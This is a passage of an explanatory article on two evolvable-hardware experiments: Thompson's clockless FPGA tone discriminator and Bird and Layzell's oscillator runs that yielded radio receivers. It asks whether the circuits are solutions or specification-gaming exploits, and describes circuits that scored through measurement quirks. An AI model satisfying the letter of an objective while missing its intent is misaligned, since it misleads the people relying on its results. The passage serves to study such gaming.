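# Thompson's evolved FPGA circuit and Bird and Layzell's evolved radio: clever designs or exploits?

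## How circuits are evolved on real hardware, and why two of them are disputed

Evolvable hardware is a branch of electronic engineering in which a computer program modelled on natural selection searches for circuit designs. The program starts with random candidates, tests them, and makes new ones from those that score best. Two circuits from the field have long been discussed outside it because people disagree about whether they did the job.

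Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the older circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and had the program search for one on a reconfigurable chip built for digital logic. The circuit it found separated the tones cleanly without a clock, using analogue effects in the silicon that the chip's makers had never intended anyone to use.

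The other case comes from *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. Layzell was trying to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Half of the runs produced them. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably when viewed on an oscilloscope. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory.

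Neither case involved a software bug, and the voltages behind the scores were real, but later accounts judge the circuits differently. The anecdote collection *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes the separation of the two tones by Thompson's circuit as "a hoped-for result" and treats only the method as surprising. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says of the radio that "it cheated", although Layzell, interviewed for the article, compared it to a child solving a common problem in an original way. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) still call it cheating in *AI Finds A Way*. Bird and Layzell had presented the radio as something close to a triumph, a device that had acquired a sensor nobody designed.

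So the disagreement is about the criteria for calling a high-scoring circuit a solution or an exploit. An exploit is a design that scores well but does not count as doing the task. The answer may differ between the two circuits.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

Both experiments used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and makes new ones by copying, recombining and mutating the better ones. Gordon and Bentley's textbook chapter *Evolving Hardware* describes the usual form for circuits, in which each candidate is a string of bits that encodes a set of components and their connections. In Thompson's experiment, the string had 1,800 bits, 18 for each of the 100 available logic cells. That allows 2^1800 configurations, a number with 542 digits, which is far too many to test them all.

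A round, or generation, begins when the program writes the first string into the chip's configuration memory, creating a physical circuit with currents running through it. A signal generator feeds the circuit test inputs (the oscillator task needs none), and an instrument measures its output. The fitness function, a formula the experimenter fixes in advance, turns those measurements into a single number. The program then loads the next string and repeats the test until every member of the population has a score.

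A common way to select parents is to draw two strings at random and keep the higher scorer, repeating until there are enough. Thompson's program instead ranked its fifty strings and gave the best one twice as many expected offspring as the one in the middle. To recombine two parents, the program cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails, so that 110100 and 101011, cut after the third bit, become 110011 and 101100. Mutation then flips a few bits at random, an average of 2.7 per 1,800-bit string in Thompson's experiment. His program also copied the best string unchanged into the next generation, so that recombination and mutation could not destroy it. The new population is then tested on the chip, and the cycle repeats.

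A random circuit almost never does anything useful. When Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived this kind of experiment on a modern chip in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, they typically had to sample a few dozen random configurations to find one that scored above zero, and they bred their first population from that one. A fitness function that rewards only fully working circuits therefore gives the search no way to build on early candidates. It has to reward small steps, some of which the designer does not want for their own sake. Layzell's fitness function gave credit for any output, including noise, for this reason.

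The score is also the only information from the bench that selection uses. Two circuits with equal scores are equally likely to be selected, even if one keeps time with a recognisable timer and the other with some quirk of a wire. A human engineer reviewing the two designs would ask how they worked, but the genetic algorithm has no step for checking this.

### Logic gates as amplifiers

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose rewritable memory sets what its logic cells do and how they connect. His model, the Xilinx XC6216, has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid, each linked to its four neighbours. Each cell has a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs (AND, OR and so on), surrounded by selector switches. Some memory bits set the function, while others set which neighbour each input comes from and what the cell passes on in each direction.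 Layzell's board was similar, but it used individual transistors instead of logic cells and connected them through a grid of programmable switches.

The XC6216 suited evolution unusually well. Xilinx published the format of its bitstream, the full file of configuration bits, so researchers knew what each bit controlled. No pattern of bits could damage the chip, so they could safely try random ones. Whitley and colleagues largely blame the end of this work on Xilinx discontinuing the series as manufacturers were turning to encrypted formats. Others in the field pointed to slow tests and poor scaling. The work revived only after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

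A cell "computes a logical function" only under certain conditions. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that acts as an amplifier with very high gain. Near its switching point, a slight change in input voltage drives the output all the way to one end of its range, +5 V or 0 V on Thompson's chip. Engineers call this saturation, and they read saturated high as 1 and saturated low as 0. But the output takes a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to get from one end to the other, and during that time its voltage is neither 1 nor 0.

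The digital abstraction is the convention of treating such circuits as though they had only the values 0 and 1. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, point out that designers who use it must suppress whatever the model ignores. If in-between voltages could affect the result, a prediction in 0s and 1s would be wrong. Design rules exist to prevent this. The most familiar is to use a clock, a regular pulse sent to the whole chip. Parts of the circuit pass on their results only at the tick, by which time every gate has settled.

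Another rule forbids uncontrolled feedback loops. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so wiring its output back to its own input creates a logical contradiction. A physical gate wired this way may hover at an intermediate voltage, and a longer loop of the same kind will typically oscillate at a rate that depends on the delays of its particular gates. Designers can use feedback safely if a clock controls when the signal passes around the loop. Without that control, a description in 0s and 1s is no longer enough to determine what the circuit will do.

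### Simulated and intrinsic evolution

A genetic algorithm can evolve circuits in simulation, where a program calculates how each candidate would behave, or on real hardware, where each candidate is run and scored by measurement. The field calls the first method extrinsic evolution and the second intrinsic evolution.

The choice between simulation and real hardware decides which designs the search can find, since a simulator contains only what its programmer put there. Bird and Layzell make this point about sensors. The programmer must specify how each feature of the surroundings affects the circuit, and must leave out most features to keep the calculation manageable. A simulated circuit could not have picked up radio emissions from the PCs in Layzell's laboratory unless somebody had first included the PCs and their emissions in the simulation.

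Real chips have physical effects that are absent from the designers' description of the system, which can be called unmodelled physics. For example, Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Another example is parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between parts of a circuit. A conventional designer leaves a safety margin for these effects, but intrinsic evolution can build on them if they raise the score.

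### Why the Sussex group dropped the rules

Researchers can evolve circuits on a real chip while still requiring a clock and banning loose feedback. These constraints would make the results easier to understand and probably easier to trust. Thompson's group chose not to impose them, and explained why before the tone experiment appeared.

Their argument starts with why human designers need rules. Thompson wrote a year later that designing a circuit on paper to use all of its physics would require considering coupled differential equations covering every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so designers split the circuit into modules, restrict how the modules interact, and synchronize them. These restrictions make the circuit behave as the simplified model predicts. A genetic algorithm on a real chip doesn't need a model, because it changes the circuit and measures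 what happens. It therefore doesn't need the rules, which would keep it from using much of what the silicon can do. Thompson wanted the search to be able to use "the genuine inherent physical behaviour of the silicon", in the hope of finding smaller and more efficient circuits.

Only experiments can show whether the excluded region contains anything useful, and the 1995 paper offers two pieces of evidence. The first is a simulation in which evolution had to produce a 1 kHz square wave from 100 logic gates without a clock. Each gate had a fixed delay of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, so parts that react in billionths of a second had to produce a signal that repeats every thousandth of a second. The best circuit in the random starting population ran at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations the best ran at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower, and scores were still rising when the group stopped because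 the simulation took too much processor time. The circuit worked by beating, the slow pulsation that appears when two nearly equal frequencies combine. The result showed that evolution can combine fast gates into a circuit that behaves slowly without a clock, although the circuit was still four times too fast and produced spikes instead of a square wave.

The other piece of evidence was a physical controller for a small two-wheeled robot that had to avoid walls using two sonars. Thompson and colleagues let the genetic algorithm choose the clock's speed and whether to synchronize each signal to it. The resulting controller needed 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (one-bit stores). A conventional design would have had timers for the sonar echoes, a central controller, and circuitry to shape the motor pulses.

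The group also found that evolution had fitted the simulated oscillator to its particular gate delays. When they drew new random delays, its performance fell to that of a randomly generated circuit. For real chips, they inferred that delays, parasitic capacitances, cross-talk between wires "and other low-level characteristics might all be used", and that engineers would have to trade this against tolerance to changes in temperature, power supply or chip. The paper is dated December 1995, so Thompson had already predicted this in writing when the tone discriminator turned out to rely on odd physics. In the radio experiment, Layzell left out capacitors knowing that evolution could use parasitic properties for timing, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone expected the circuit to pick up signals from nearby PCs.

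### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For an evolved circuit, the literal specification is the fitness function together with the test set-up that feeds it, and the intended outcome is a circuit that does what the designers wanted. No formula can measure that directly, so the fitness function measures a stand-in, or proxy, such as the steadiness of a frequency over two milliseconds. A circuit that does well on the proxy but fails to do what the designers wanted is gaming the specification.

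The hardware papers use "exploit" as a verb meaning only "make use of", without implying cheating. The definition does not settle cases by itself. Krakovna and colleagues put welcome surprises and gaming on one spectrum and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The phrase "intended outcome" is hard to apply to these two circuits because the designers also intended to let the search freely find designs they had not imagined.

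## Thompson's tone discriminator: how it was evolved and how it works

Thompson gave the genetic algorithm a 10-by-10 corner of the XC6216's cells and fixed its input and output points before the run. The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. He wanted the output to go to +5 V as soon as one tone was present and to 0 V for the other, and it didn't matter which was which. The other 3,996 cells produced constant values. The search could not use the chip's longer wires, so a signal could pass only from a cell to one of its neighbours. Thompson saw the task as a first step towards pattern recognition, though he could imagine such a circuit decoding data sent over a telephone line as two alternating tones.

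The task is trivial with a clock. Davidson (1997) explains in *Creatures from primordial silicon* that a designer would count the clock ticks between peaks of the input, and the 1 kHz tone would give ten times as many as the 10 kHz tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, because a capacitor takes a predictable time to charge through a resistor, and the circuit could compare that time with the period of the input. Thompson allowed neither, so the circuit had to distinguish waves with periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds using only 100 cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. Even the shorter period is more than 20,000 times as long as a cell's delay.

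Chaining cells together would not bridge that gap. Delaying a signal by 50 microseconds, half of the shorter period, would take at least 10,000 cells in a row, more than twice as many as the chip has. A feedback loop can reuse cells, but a signal goes round a small loop in a few dozen nanoseconds, which is far too fast to time a millisecond unless something counts the laps. Davidson reports that Thompson thought a clock made from a ring of cells was unlikely to evolve, since it would need far more than the 100 available. Many people told Thompson that the task was impossible, and Taubes (1998), in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, compared it to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch, without counting.

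### The fitness function and its two constants

Before each test, the equipment reset the chip to clear anything left over from the previous circuit. It then fed the new circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, with no gaps. The order was random and changed every time, so a circuit could not score by stepping through a fixed sequence. (For ease of implementation, the tones were really 1.042 and 10.416 kHz.)

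An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. A microcontroller divided the burst into 256 slices and converted the integrator's result for each slice into an 8-bit number. Software then added up the 256 numbers, so the largest possible total is 65,280. An output that is high half the time gives a little over 30,000.

The fitness function compares the readings for the two tones:

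fitness = (1/10) × | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

where k1 = 1/30730.746 and k2 = 1/30527.973. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit can score equally well by going high for either tone.

Averaging the output lets the score reward small improvements. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and logic 1. With the integrator, a circuit gains a small advantage over others if its average output is slightly higher for one tone than for the other, however messy the output looks.

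The constants k1 and k2 are meant to give a score of zero to any circuit that just copies its input to its output. Such a circuit should score zero because both tones are high half of the time and so have the same average voltage, but the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Judging by the constants, a copied 1 kHz wave gave a reading of about 30,731 and a copied 10 kHz wave about 30,528, which is 0.66 per cent less. Multiplying by k1 and k2 divides each reading by its typical value, giving 1, so the five readings for each tone add up to 5 and the difference between the totals is zero.

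When both constants were 1, the search got stuck on circuits that copied the input. With those values, a copying circuit scored only about a third of one per cent of a perfect score, but circuits that ignored the input scored nothing apart from noise. (A perfect discriminator's output is steadily high for one tone, which gives about twice the reading of a copied wave, and gives a reading of roughly zero for the other.) Thompson found that the copying circuits became an "inescapable local optimum", a design that scores better than anything within a few small changes of it, even though much better designs exist further away.

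Almost anyone would call those copying circuits exploits. They scored points through a quirk of the measuring equipment, without separating the tones. Thompson called them useless and corrected the formula, so he did not accept every circuit that scored well on real voltages.

The correction has a small side effect. A circuit that outputs a constant +5 V gives the same reading for both tones, but because those readings are multiplied by unequal constants, it still earns about 0.7 per cent of a perfect score. The best circuit in the first random population was of this kind, though this time the search did not get stuck. Thompson attributed the circuit's score, slightly above zero, to noise, but the printed constants would have given it a small positive score even without noise.

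### From generation 0 to generation 4,100

Testing one circuit took five seconds, so a generation of fifty took a little over four minutes and the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson photographed the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope at various stages of the run.

By generation 220, the best circuit was basically copying its input. The corrected formula gives no credit for copying, so any real advantage must have come from differences between its output and a pure copy. The one visible difference was that the oscilloscope line blurred during the high half of the wave, because the output was oscillating faster than the chip can switch between logic values. The swings never reached 0 or 1 and stayed around a voltage slightly below the normal high level. A hundred generations later, the output also occasionally dropped to 0 V briefly.

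At generation 650, the circuit's output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional pulses to a low voltage, but still copied the input for the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output for the 1 kHz tone was almost perfectly steady at +5 V. The formula gives this circuit about half the maximum score because its output averages 5 V for one tone and 2.5 V for the other, and the largest possible difference is 5 V.

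The best circuit of generation 1,400 no longer produced a clean output for either tone. Its output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, but both waveforms were strange. The fitness function measured only the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, so a messy output could beat a clean one if its averages were further apart. The waveforms remained strange for more than a thousand generations. Thompson wrote that those of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the circuit was using its gates as analogue amplifiers.

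By generation 2,800, the output had swapped, and was now low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The swap did not affect the score, because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference. Thompson had allowed both versions on the principle that a search finds a solution more easily when there are more of them. The only remaining fault was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. The photograph from generation 3,500 shows the behaviour he wanted, although rare spikes not visible in the photograph persisted until about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations or so brought no visible change.

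Thompson's test measured how far apart a circuit's average voltages were for the two tones. It did not score answers as right or wrong, so it had no success rate. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling, mistakenly says the circuit identified either tone more than 50 per cent of the time by generation 1,400.

Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places. Thompson tracked the average difference between pairs in his population of fifty and found that the strings had become closely related before the scores began to rise. According to the conventional view of genetic algorithms at the time, this should not happen before the search makes progress. Thompson set the mutation rate using his colleague Inman Harvey's theory of evolution in populations that have already converged, along with a little experimentation. The finished circuit therefore came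 from many small changes to one family of designs.

Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When the input changed from one tone to the other, its output switched cleanly between 0 V and +5 V with no visible delay. He also tried square waves between 0.625 and 31.25 kHz, almost all at frequencies that had not been used during evolution. The output was a steady +5 V for everything above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V for everything below about 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly back and forth and spent more time at 0 V as the frequency fell. The circuit could therefore sort tones in general into high and low, not just the two used in evolution, which were both well clear of the boundary. However, the boundary moved with temperature, and the circuit worked less well elsewhere on the chip.

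### The clamping test and the grey cells

The wiring diagram of the final circuit is full of feedback paths and has no recognisable modules. To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced every route through wires and cells that led to the output. He assumed that a cell's output might depend on all of its inputs, even inputs that its logical function did not use, because nobody knew how such cells behave in unclocked loops. About half of the cells and wires had no route to the output, and he removed them from the diagram.

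A cell can be connected on the diagram without doing anything useful, so Thompson next ran a clamping test. Clamping a cell fixes the output of its function at 0 or 1, so that it can no longer respond to anything. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and measured the score. If the score dropped, the program released the cell. If not, it left the cell clamped and tried another. It built up the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without lowering the score.

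These tests were longer than the ones used during evolution so that they would detect smaller losses, but they still missed some. Clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner did too little damage for the program to detect, although clamping all of them made the circuit clearly worse. Thompson settled these cases himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for occasional spikes.

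Thirty-two cells remained. To his surprise, they included some he had already removed from the diagram because no wired path led from them to the output. He shaded these grey. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Two working connections ran across another grey cell, at the bottom right, on their way to other cells, but no neighbour used the result of that cell's own function. Clamping that function still degraded the circuit severely.

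Popular accounts differ on the number of cells and make the grey cells more dramatic. Taubes says that the circuit used 32 cells and that Thompson could hold the other 68 constant, so the 32 include the unconnected cells. Davidson counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" that had no route to the output. Damn Interesting probably got its figure of 37 from Davidson, but if the circuit had needed 37 cells, Thompson could have held only 63 constant. Whitley and colleagues write that the circuit used 100 logic gates, which is the number of cells available to evolution.

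Davidson also says that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five cells, and Damn Interesting says that disabling any one of them destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart. But clamping one of the cells in the top-left corner did only slight damage, which contradicts Damn Interesting's claim.

The often-repeated comparison with human designs is also less rigorous than it sounds. Thompson told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock. This was an expert's estimate, and nobody had built a rival circuit under the same restrictions. In the paper, Thompson called it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used much less silicon, but added that such claims are always open to attack from "genius designers".

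At first Thompson could only guess how a cell might influence a circuit it wasn't connected to. The paper suggests that a rapid change in one cell could disturb another through the shared power-supply wiring, or that a changing signal in one component could induce a voltage in the one beside it through electromagnetic coupling. Taubes adds a third possibility, an interaction through the silicon underneath the transistors. Taubes also reports that some of Thompson's evolved circuits came to depend on the PC running the genetic algorithm, and that one of them failed at a public demonstration after Thompson slightly changed the program.

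The main mechanism was just as unclear. Thompson suspected that the feedback loops produced delayed versions of the input, which interfered with the original in a way that depended on its frequency. He told Davidson, "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works."

### How the circuit tells the tones apart

By 1999, Thompson and Layzell had worked out most of the mechanism. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram. They knew this was not the whole truth, because the diagram contained several feedback loops with no clock to control them. But they used it to divide the circuit into three parts, A, B and C, and it showed something unexpected about the circuit's behavior when the input is high.

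Many of the gates were types such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output by itself. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. The gate then cuts any feedback loop that runs through its other input, because the loop's signal can't change the output. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates cuts every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates there settle on fixed values and hold them until the input goes low again.

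Part C supplies the output. Its central component is a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While part B is static, the multiplexer passes on its own output, which returns to it after an even number of inversions and a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. The inversions cancel out, so a 1 comes back as a 1 and a 0 as a 0. A loop like this can oscillate for a while, but it is most stable when it holds its value. Only part C could still be active while the input was high, so Thompson and Layzell examined the output closely and found that it was steady too.

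They also found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, so they tested the circuit with single pulses, which it had never received during evolution. After one short pulse of 50 microseconds (the high half of a 10 kHz cycle), the output went high, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse of 500 microseconds (the high half of a 1 kHz cycle) returned it to low. The output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. How long the input stayed low made no difference, and as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side was enough to mark off a pulse.

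The circuit therefore responds to how long the input has just been high, rather than directly to its frequency. The threshold lies somewhere between about 110 and 310 microseconds, to judge from the frequencies at which Thompson had seen the output begin and stop switching back and forth. The test used square waves that are high for exactly half of each cycle, so the length of each pulse was enough to tell the frequencies apart. But a 1 kHz signal made of 50-microsecond pulses with long gaps between them should, on these findings, produce the same output as the 10 kHz tone.

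A long pulse lasts 500,000 nanoseconds, and the gates are inactive for all but the first 20. Yet almost as soon as the pulse ends, the output reflects how long it was.

Thompson and Layzell therefore looked for hidden activity in several ways. A chip of this kind draws most of its power when voltages inside it change, so they monitored its power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit could still tell pulses apart, and saw no activity during the pulse. Spikes too brief to show up at the pin could still have been circulating, so they built a detector from two spare cells on the chip. It was designed to catch any spike strong enough to keep going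 round a loop for tens of microseconds, but it detected none.

Next they tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. They simulated it with PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, using a wide range of time delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never distinguished long pulses from short ones. They also rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, because the FPGA makes its gates out of multiplexers, and imitated the relative delays. That version failed too. The circuit's timing therefore depended on something missing from both the logic diagram and their model of the electronics.

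Thompson and Layzell went back through the evolutionary record to the first circuit that had responded to the frequency of its input. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then kept oscillating at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor had oscillated at the lower frequency whatever the pulse. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had changed only such things as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function ignored. These changes made no difference in terms of 0s and 1s, but they gave the circuit its first ability to tell one pulse from another.

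The final circuit still works in a similar way. While the input is high, part A is static. When the input falls, the loops in part A begin to oscillate in one of two forms, depending on the length of the pulse. The difference appears within the first 100 nanoseconds. Parts B and C convert it into a steady high or low output, which the loop in part C holds while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell understood this later stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

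They did not find out what makes part A start differently after a long pulse. Something in the chip must change slowly while the gates are static, and leave part A in a slightly different condition when the pulse ends. Their tests had ruled out circulating spikes and other activity in the gates, as well as beating between two oscillations, which was how the group's earlier simulated oscillator worked. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and the gradual warming of the chip by its own current. Because no signals move during the pulse, they could also reject Thompson's earlier idea that delayed signals interfere with the input.

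The remaining guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. If so, the evolved circuit used something inside the chip as a rough substitute for the external resistor and capacitor that Thompson had withheld. But he and Layzell said they could not be sure. The simulation had included parasitic capacitances over a wide range of values without reproducing the effect, so if the guess is right, the capacitance must be one they had not thought to model.

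The grey cells have a smaller role than popular accounts suggest. They all lie on or next to the paths that carry signals from part A to parts B and C. The exact delays on these paths are crucial because B and C have to catch a difference that appears within 100 nanoseconds. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, they saw much the same faults as when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore seem to fine-tune the timing of nearby signals, while the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart depends mainly on the unexplained slow change in part A.

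Some circuits with feedback behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change for good, and a five-second test would not reveal such a fault. In Thompson's circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back into the same fixed state, about a thousand times a second for the slower tone. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that the circuit was very unlikely to develop such a fault, although they still could not say what it was using to measure the pulse.

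## The oscillator experiment that produced radio receivers

Thompson and Layzell could not put a probe inside the FPGA, and routing its internal signals to an outside pin sometimes changed how the circuit behaved. Layzell had by then built a board that avoided much of this problem. It holds ordinary components on plug-in cards, and an experimenter can measure the voltage of any wire between them (Layzell, 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*). An FPGA also limits researchers to the cells and wiring its manufacturer chose, whereas Layzell wanted to find out which basic components suit evolution best. His first circuits on the board were the first that anyone had evolved from individual transistors on real hardware.

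Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe what happened when Layzell went on to evolve oscillators with it.

### The Evolvable Motherboard

The board is a triangular grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches at the crossings. Closing a switch joins two wires, so the pattern of open and closed switches defines a circuit. Up to six cards plug into the grid, and they can carry anything from single transistors to complete integrated circuits. Each card connects to up to eight of the grid's wires and has eight more connections for power, inputs and outputs. A PC can set all the switches in less than a millisecond. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10^420.

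Most of those circuits are useless. About half the bits in a random string are 1s, each of which closes a switch, and closing half of the switches connects practically every wire to every other, which shorts out the transistors. In his first experiments, Layzell made mutation more likely to open a switch than to close one. Later he encoded the circuits so that each row of the grid could have at most four closed switches.

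Layzell also had to make sure that no circuit could destroy the board, since each switch can carry only about 25 milliamps. A closed switch has a resistance of more than 50 ohms, and any direct short between the power lines passes through at least two switches, for a total of more than 100 ohms. A 2.5-volt supply can't drive more than 25 milliamps through that resistance, so he could protect the board by keeping the voltage low.

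Each switch is a semiconductor device that behaves like a small resistor when closed and also has a little capacitance and inductance, so the switches affected the circuits they connected. Evolution made use of this from the start. In one experiment, Layzell had the genetic algorithm improve a poor NOT gate made from a single transistor. Over about 470 generations the gate's score tripled, although the transistor was still doing the same job. Most of the gain came from joining the transistor to 0 V through every spare path on the board. Resistors in parallel have a lower combined resistance than any one of them alone, which gave the gate a larger output swing.

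Another run had ten transistors available for a NOT gate, which normally needs far fewer. The best circuit used eight. Most of these were only partly connected and worked as diodes (components that conduct in one direction), but unplugging any of the eight made the circuit fail.

### A 25 kHz oscillator without a capacitor

For the oscillator experiment, Layzell again supplied ten bipolar transistors, in which a small current at one terminal controls a larger current between the other two. The target frequency was 25 kHz, so the output had to repeat every 40 microseconds.

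Transistors react much faster than that, and a conventional oscillator slows them down with a capacitor and a resistor. The capacitor stores charge, and the resistor limits how quickly the charge can drain away. As it drains, the voltage falls according to

V = V0 × e^(−t/RC)

where V0 is the starting voltage, t the time, R the resistance and C the capacitance. After a time equal to R times C, about 37 per cent of the voltage is left. The rest of the circuit switches over when the voltage passes some threshold, the capacitor recharges, and the cycle begins again. A slower oscillator needs a larger product RC. With a 10,000-ohm resistor, a delay of 40 microseconds takes a capacitor of about 4 nanofarads.

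All but the smallest capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so manufacturers generally put them outside it, at some expense. Bird and Layzell give this as the practical reason for trying to do without them. The stray capacitance already in a circuit is often only a few picofarads, so getting the same delay from it would take a resistance about a thousand times larger. Thompson's tone discriminator had encouraged Layzell to think that evolution could find a way to keep time without capacitors.

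Starting from transistors made the task harder. Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate easily, as do loops of operational amplifiers, which have high gain. A single transistor amplifies properly only when the voltages and currents at its terminals, called its operating point, are within a certain range. A network of transistors will not oscillate until its operating points are right, and random wiring almost never sets them correctly.

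Layzell's preliminary runs confirmed this. When he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, circuits that oscillated were too rare for the search to get started. He then rewarded the amplitude of any output, including noise. An oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back to its input, so a circuit that amplifies noise has at least some of its transistors working in a useful range. The search therefore began by selecting for amplifiers, which gave it something to build on long before any circuit oscillated.

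### What the fitness function measured

A frequency-to-voltage converter between the board and the PC turned the frequency of the circuit's output into a steady voltage, which the PC recorded instead of the waveform itself. Three volts represented 25 kHz, and the converter's range of 0 to 6 V covered frequencies up to 50 kHz. The converter responded only to signals with an amplitude above 10 millivolts.

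Layzell used the converter to prevent aliasing, an error caused by sampling a signal too slowly. The PC took a reading every 100 microseconds. At that rate, a 35 kHz wave sampled directly would have given the same readings as a 25 kHz one, and the genetic algorithm could have settled on the wrong frequency.

After loading each circuit, the program waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle. It then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. A complete test took about 8 milliseconds, compared with five seconds in Thompson's experiment.

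The fitness function is most naturally read as:

fitness = a + k × (fmin / fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the amplitude of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over the 20 readings. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are fmin and fmax, and ftarget is 25 kHz. The constant k is the converter's ratio of volts to hertz, so multiplying by it puts the frequency part of the score in volts, like the amplitude.

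The amplitude term gives credit for any output, whatever its frequency and however irregular it is.

The ratio fmin/fmax rewards a steady frequency. It equals 1 if all 20 readings are the same. If the readings range from 20 to 30 kHz, the ratio is two-thirds, and the circuit loses a third of its credit for frequency even if the average is exactly right.

The last bracket rewards frequencies close to the target. It rises in step with the frequency up to 25 kHz, then falls at the same rate and reaches zero at 50 kHz, the top of the converter's range. Outputs at 20 and 30 kHz score the same because both are 5 kHz off. Without the absolute value, the bracket would simplify to f, and a circuit could always score more by oscillating at a higher frequency.

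Layzell set the 60 Hz floor to stop circuits from getting frequency credit for mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain. Above the floor, a small improvement in frequency always brings a small improvement in fitness.

A perfectly steady output at 25 kHz scores 3 V for frequency. The output's amplitude does not affect that part of the score, as long as the signal is strong enough for the converter to register. A faint signal could therefore receive nearly the full frequency score.

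### Ten oscillators from twenty runs

Layzell used the same general type of genetic algorithm as Thompson. In the New Scientist news story *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Graham-Rowe (2002) quotes Layzell as saying that a clear winner emerged after several thousand generations.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Their frequencies were within 1 per cent of 25 kHz, and their amplitudes were at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. (The group's slow oscillator of 1995 had existed only in simulation.)

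How the ten circuits keep time is largely unknown. Layzell probed a typical one with an oscilloscope and found that, unlike the simulated oscillator, it did not work by beating. When he swapped its transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent, or 7.5 kHz. Layzell had noted that the gain of one common model, the BC109, varies from 200 to 800 from one transistor to another, and that conventional designers add extra components so that their circuits do not depend on the exact value. The oscillator experiment did not favour circuits with that kind of protection.

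Simulation did not help either. A simulated version with all the parasitic capacitance expected in the physical circuit failed to oscillate, just as simulation had failed to reproduce the tone discriminator. Bird and Layzell concluded that the programmable switches were almost certainly important. A probe can reach the wires on either side of a switch but not the circuitry inside it, so the parts that now seemed to matter most were the only ones on the board that could not be probed. In 1998 Layzell had planned to get around this by rebuilding evolved circuits with plain resistors in place of the switches. If a circuit depended on the capacitance of a switch, the rebuilt version should behave differently. The 2002 paper reports no such test on the oscillators.

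Some other circuits scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. A 10-millivolt signal is barely strong enough for the converter to register, and a 50-millivolt signal is half as strong as the output of the weakest real oscillator.

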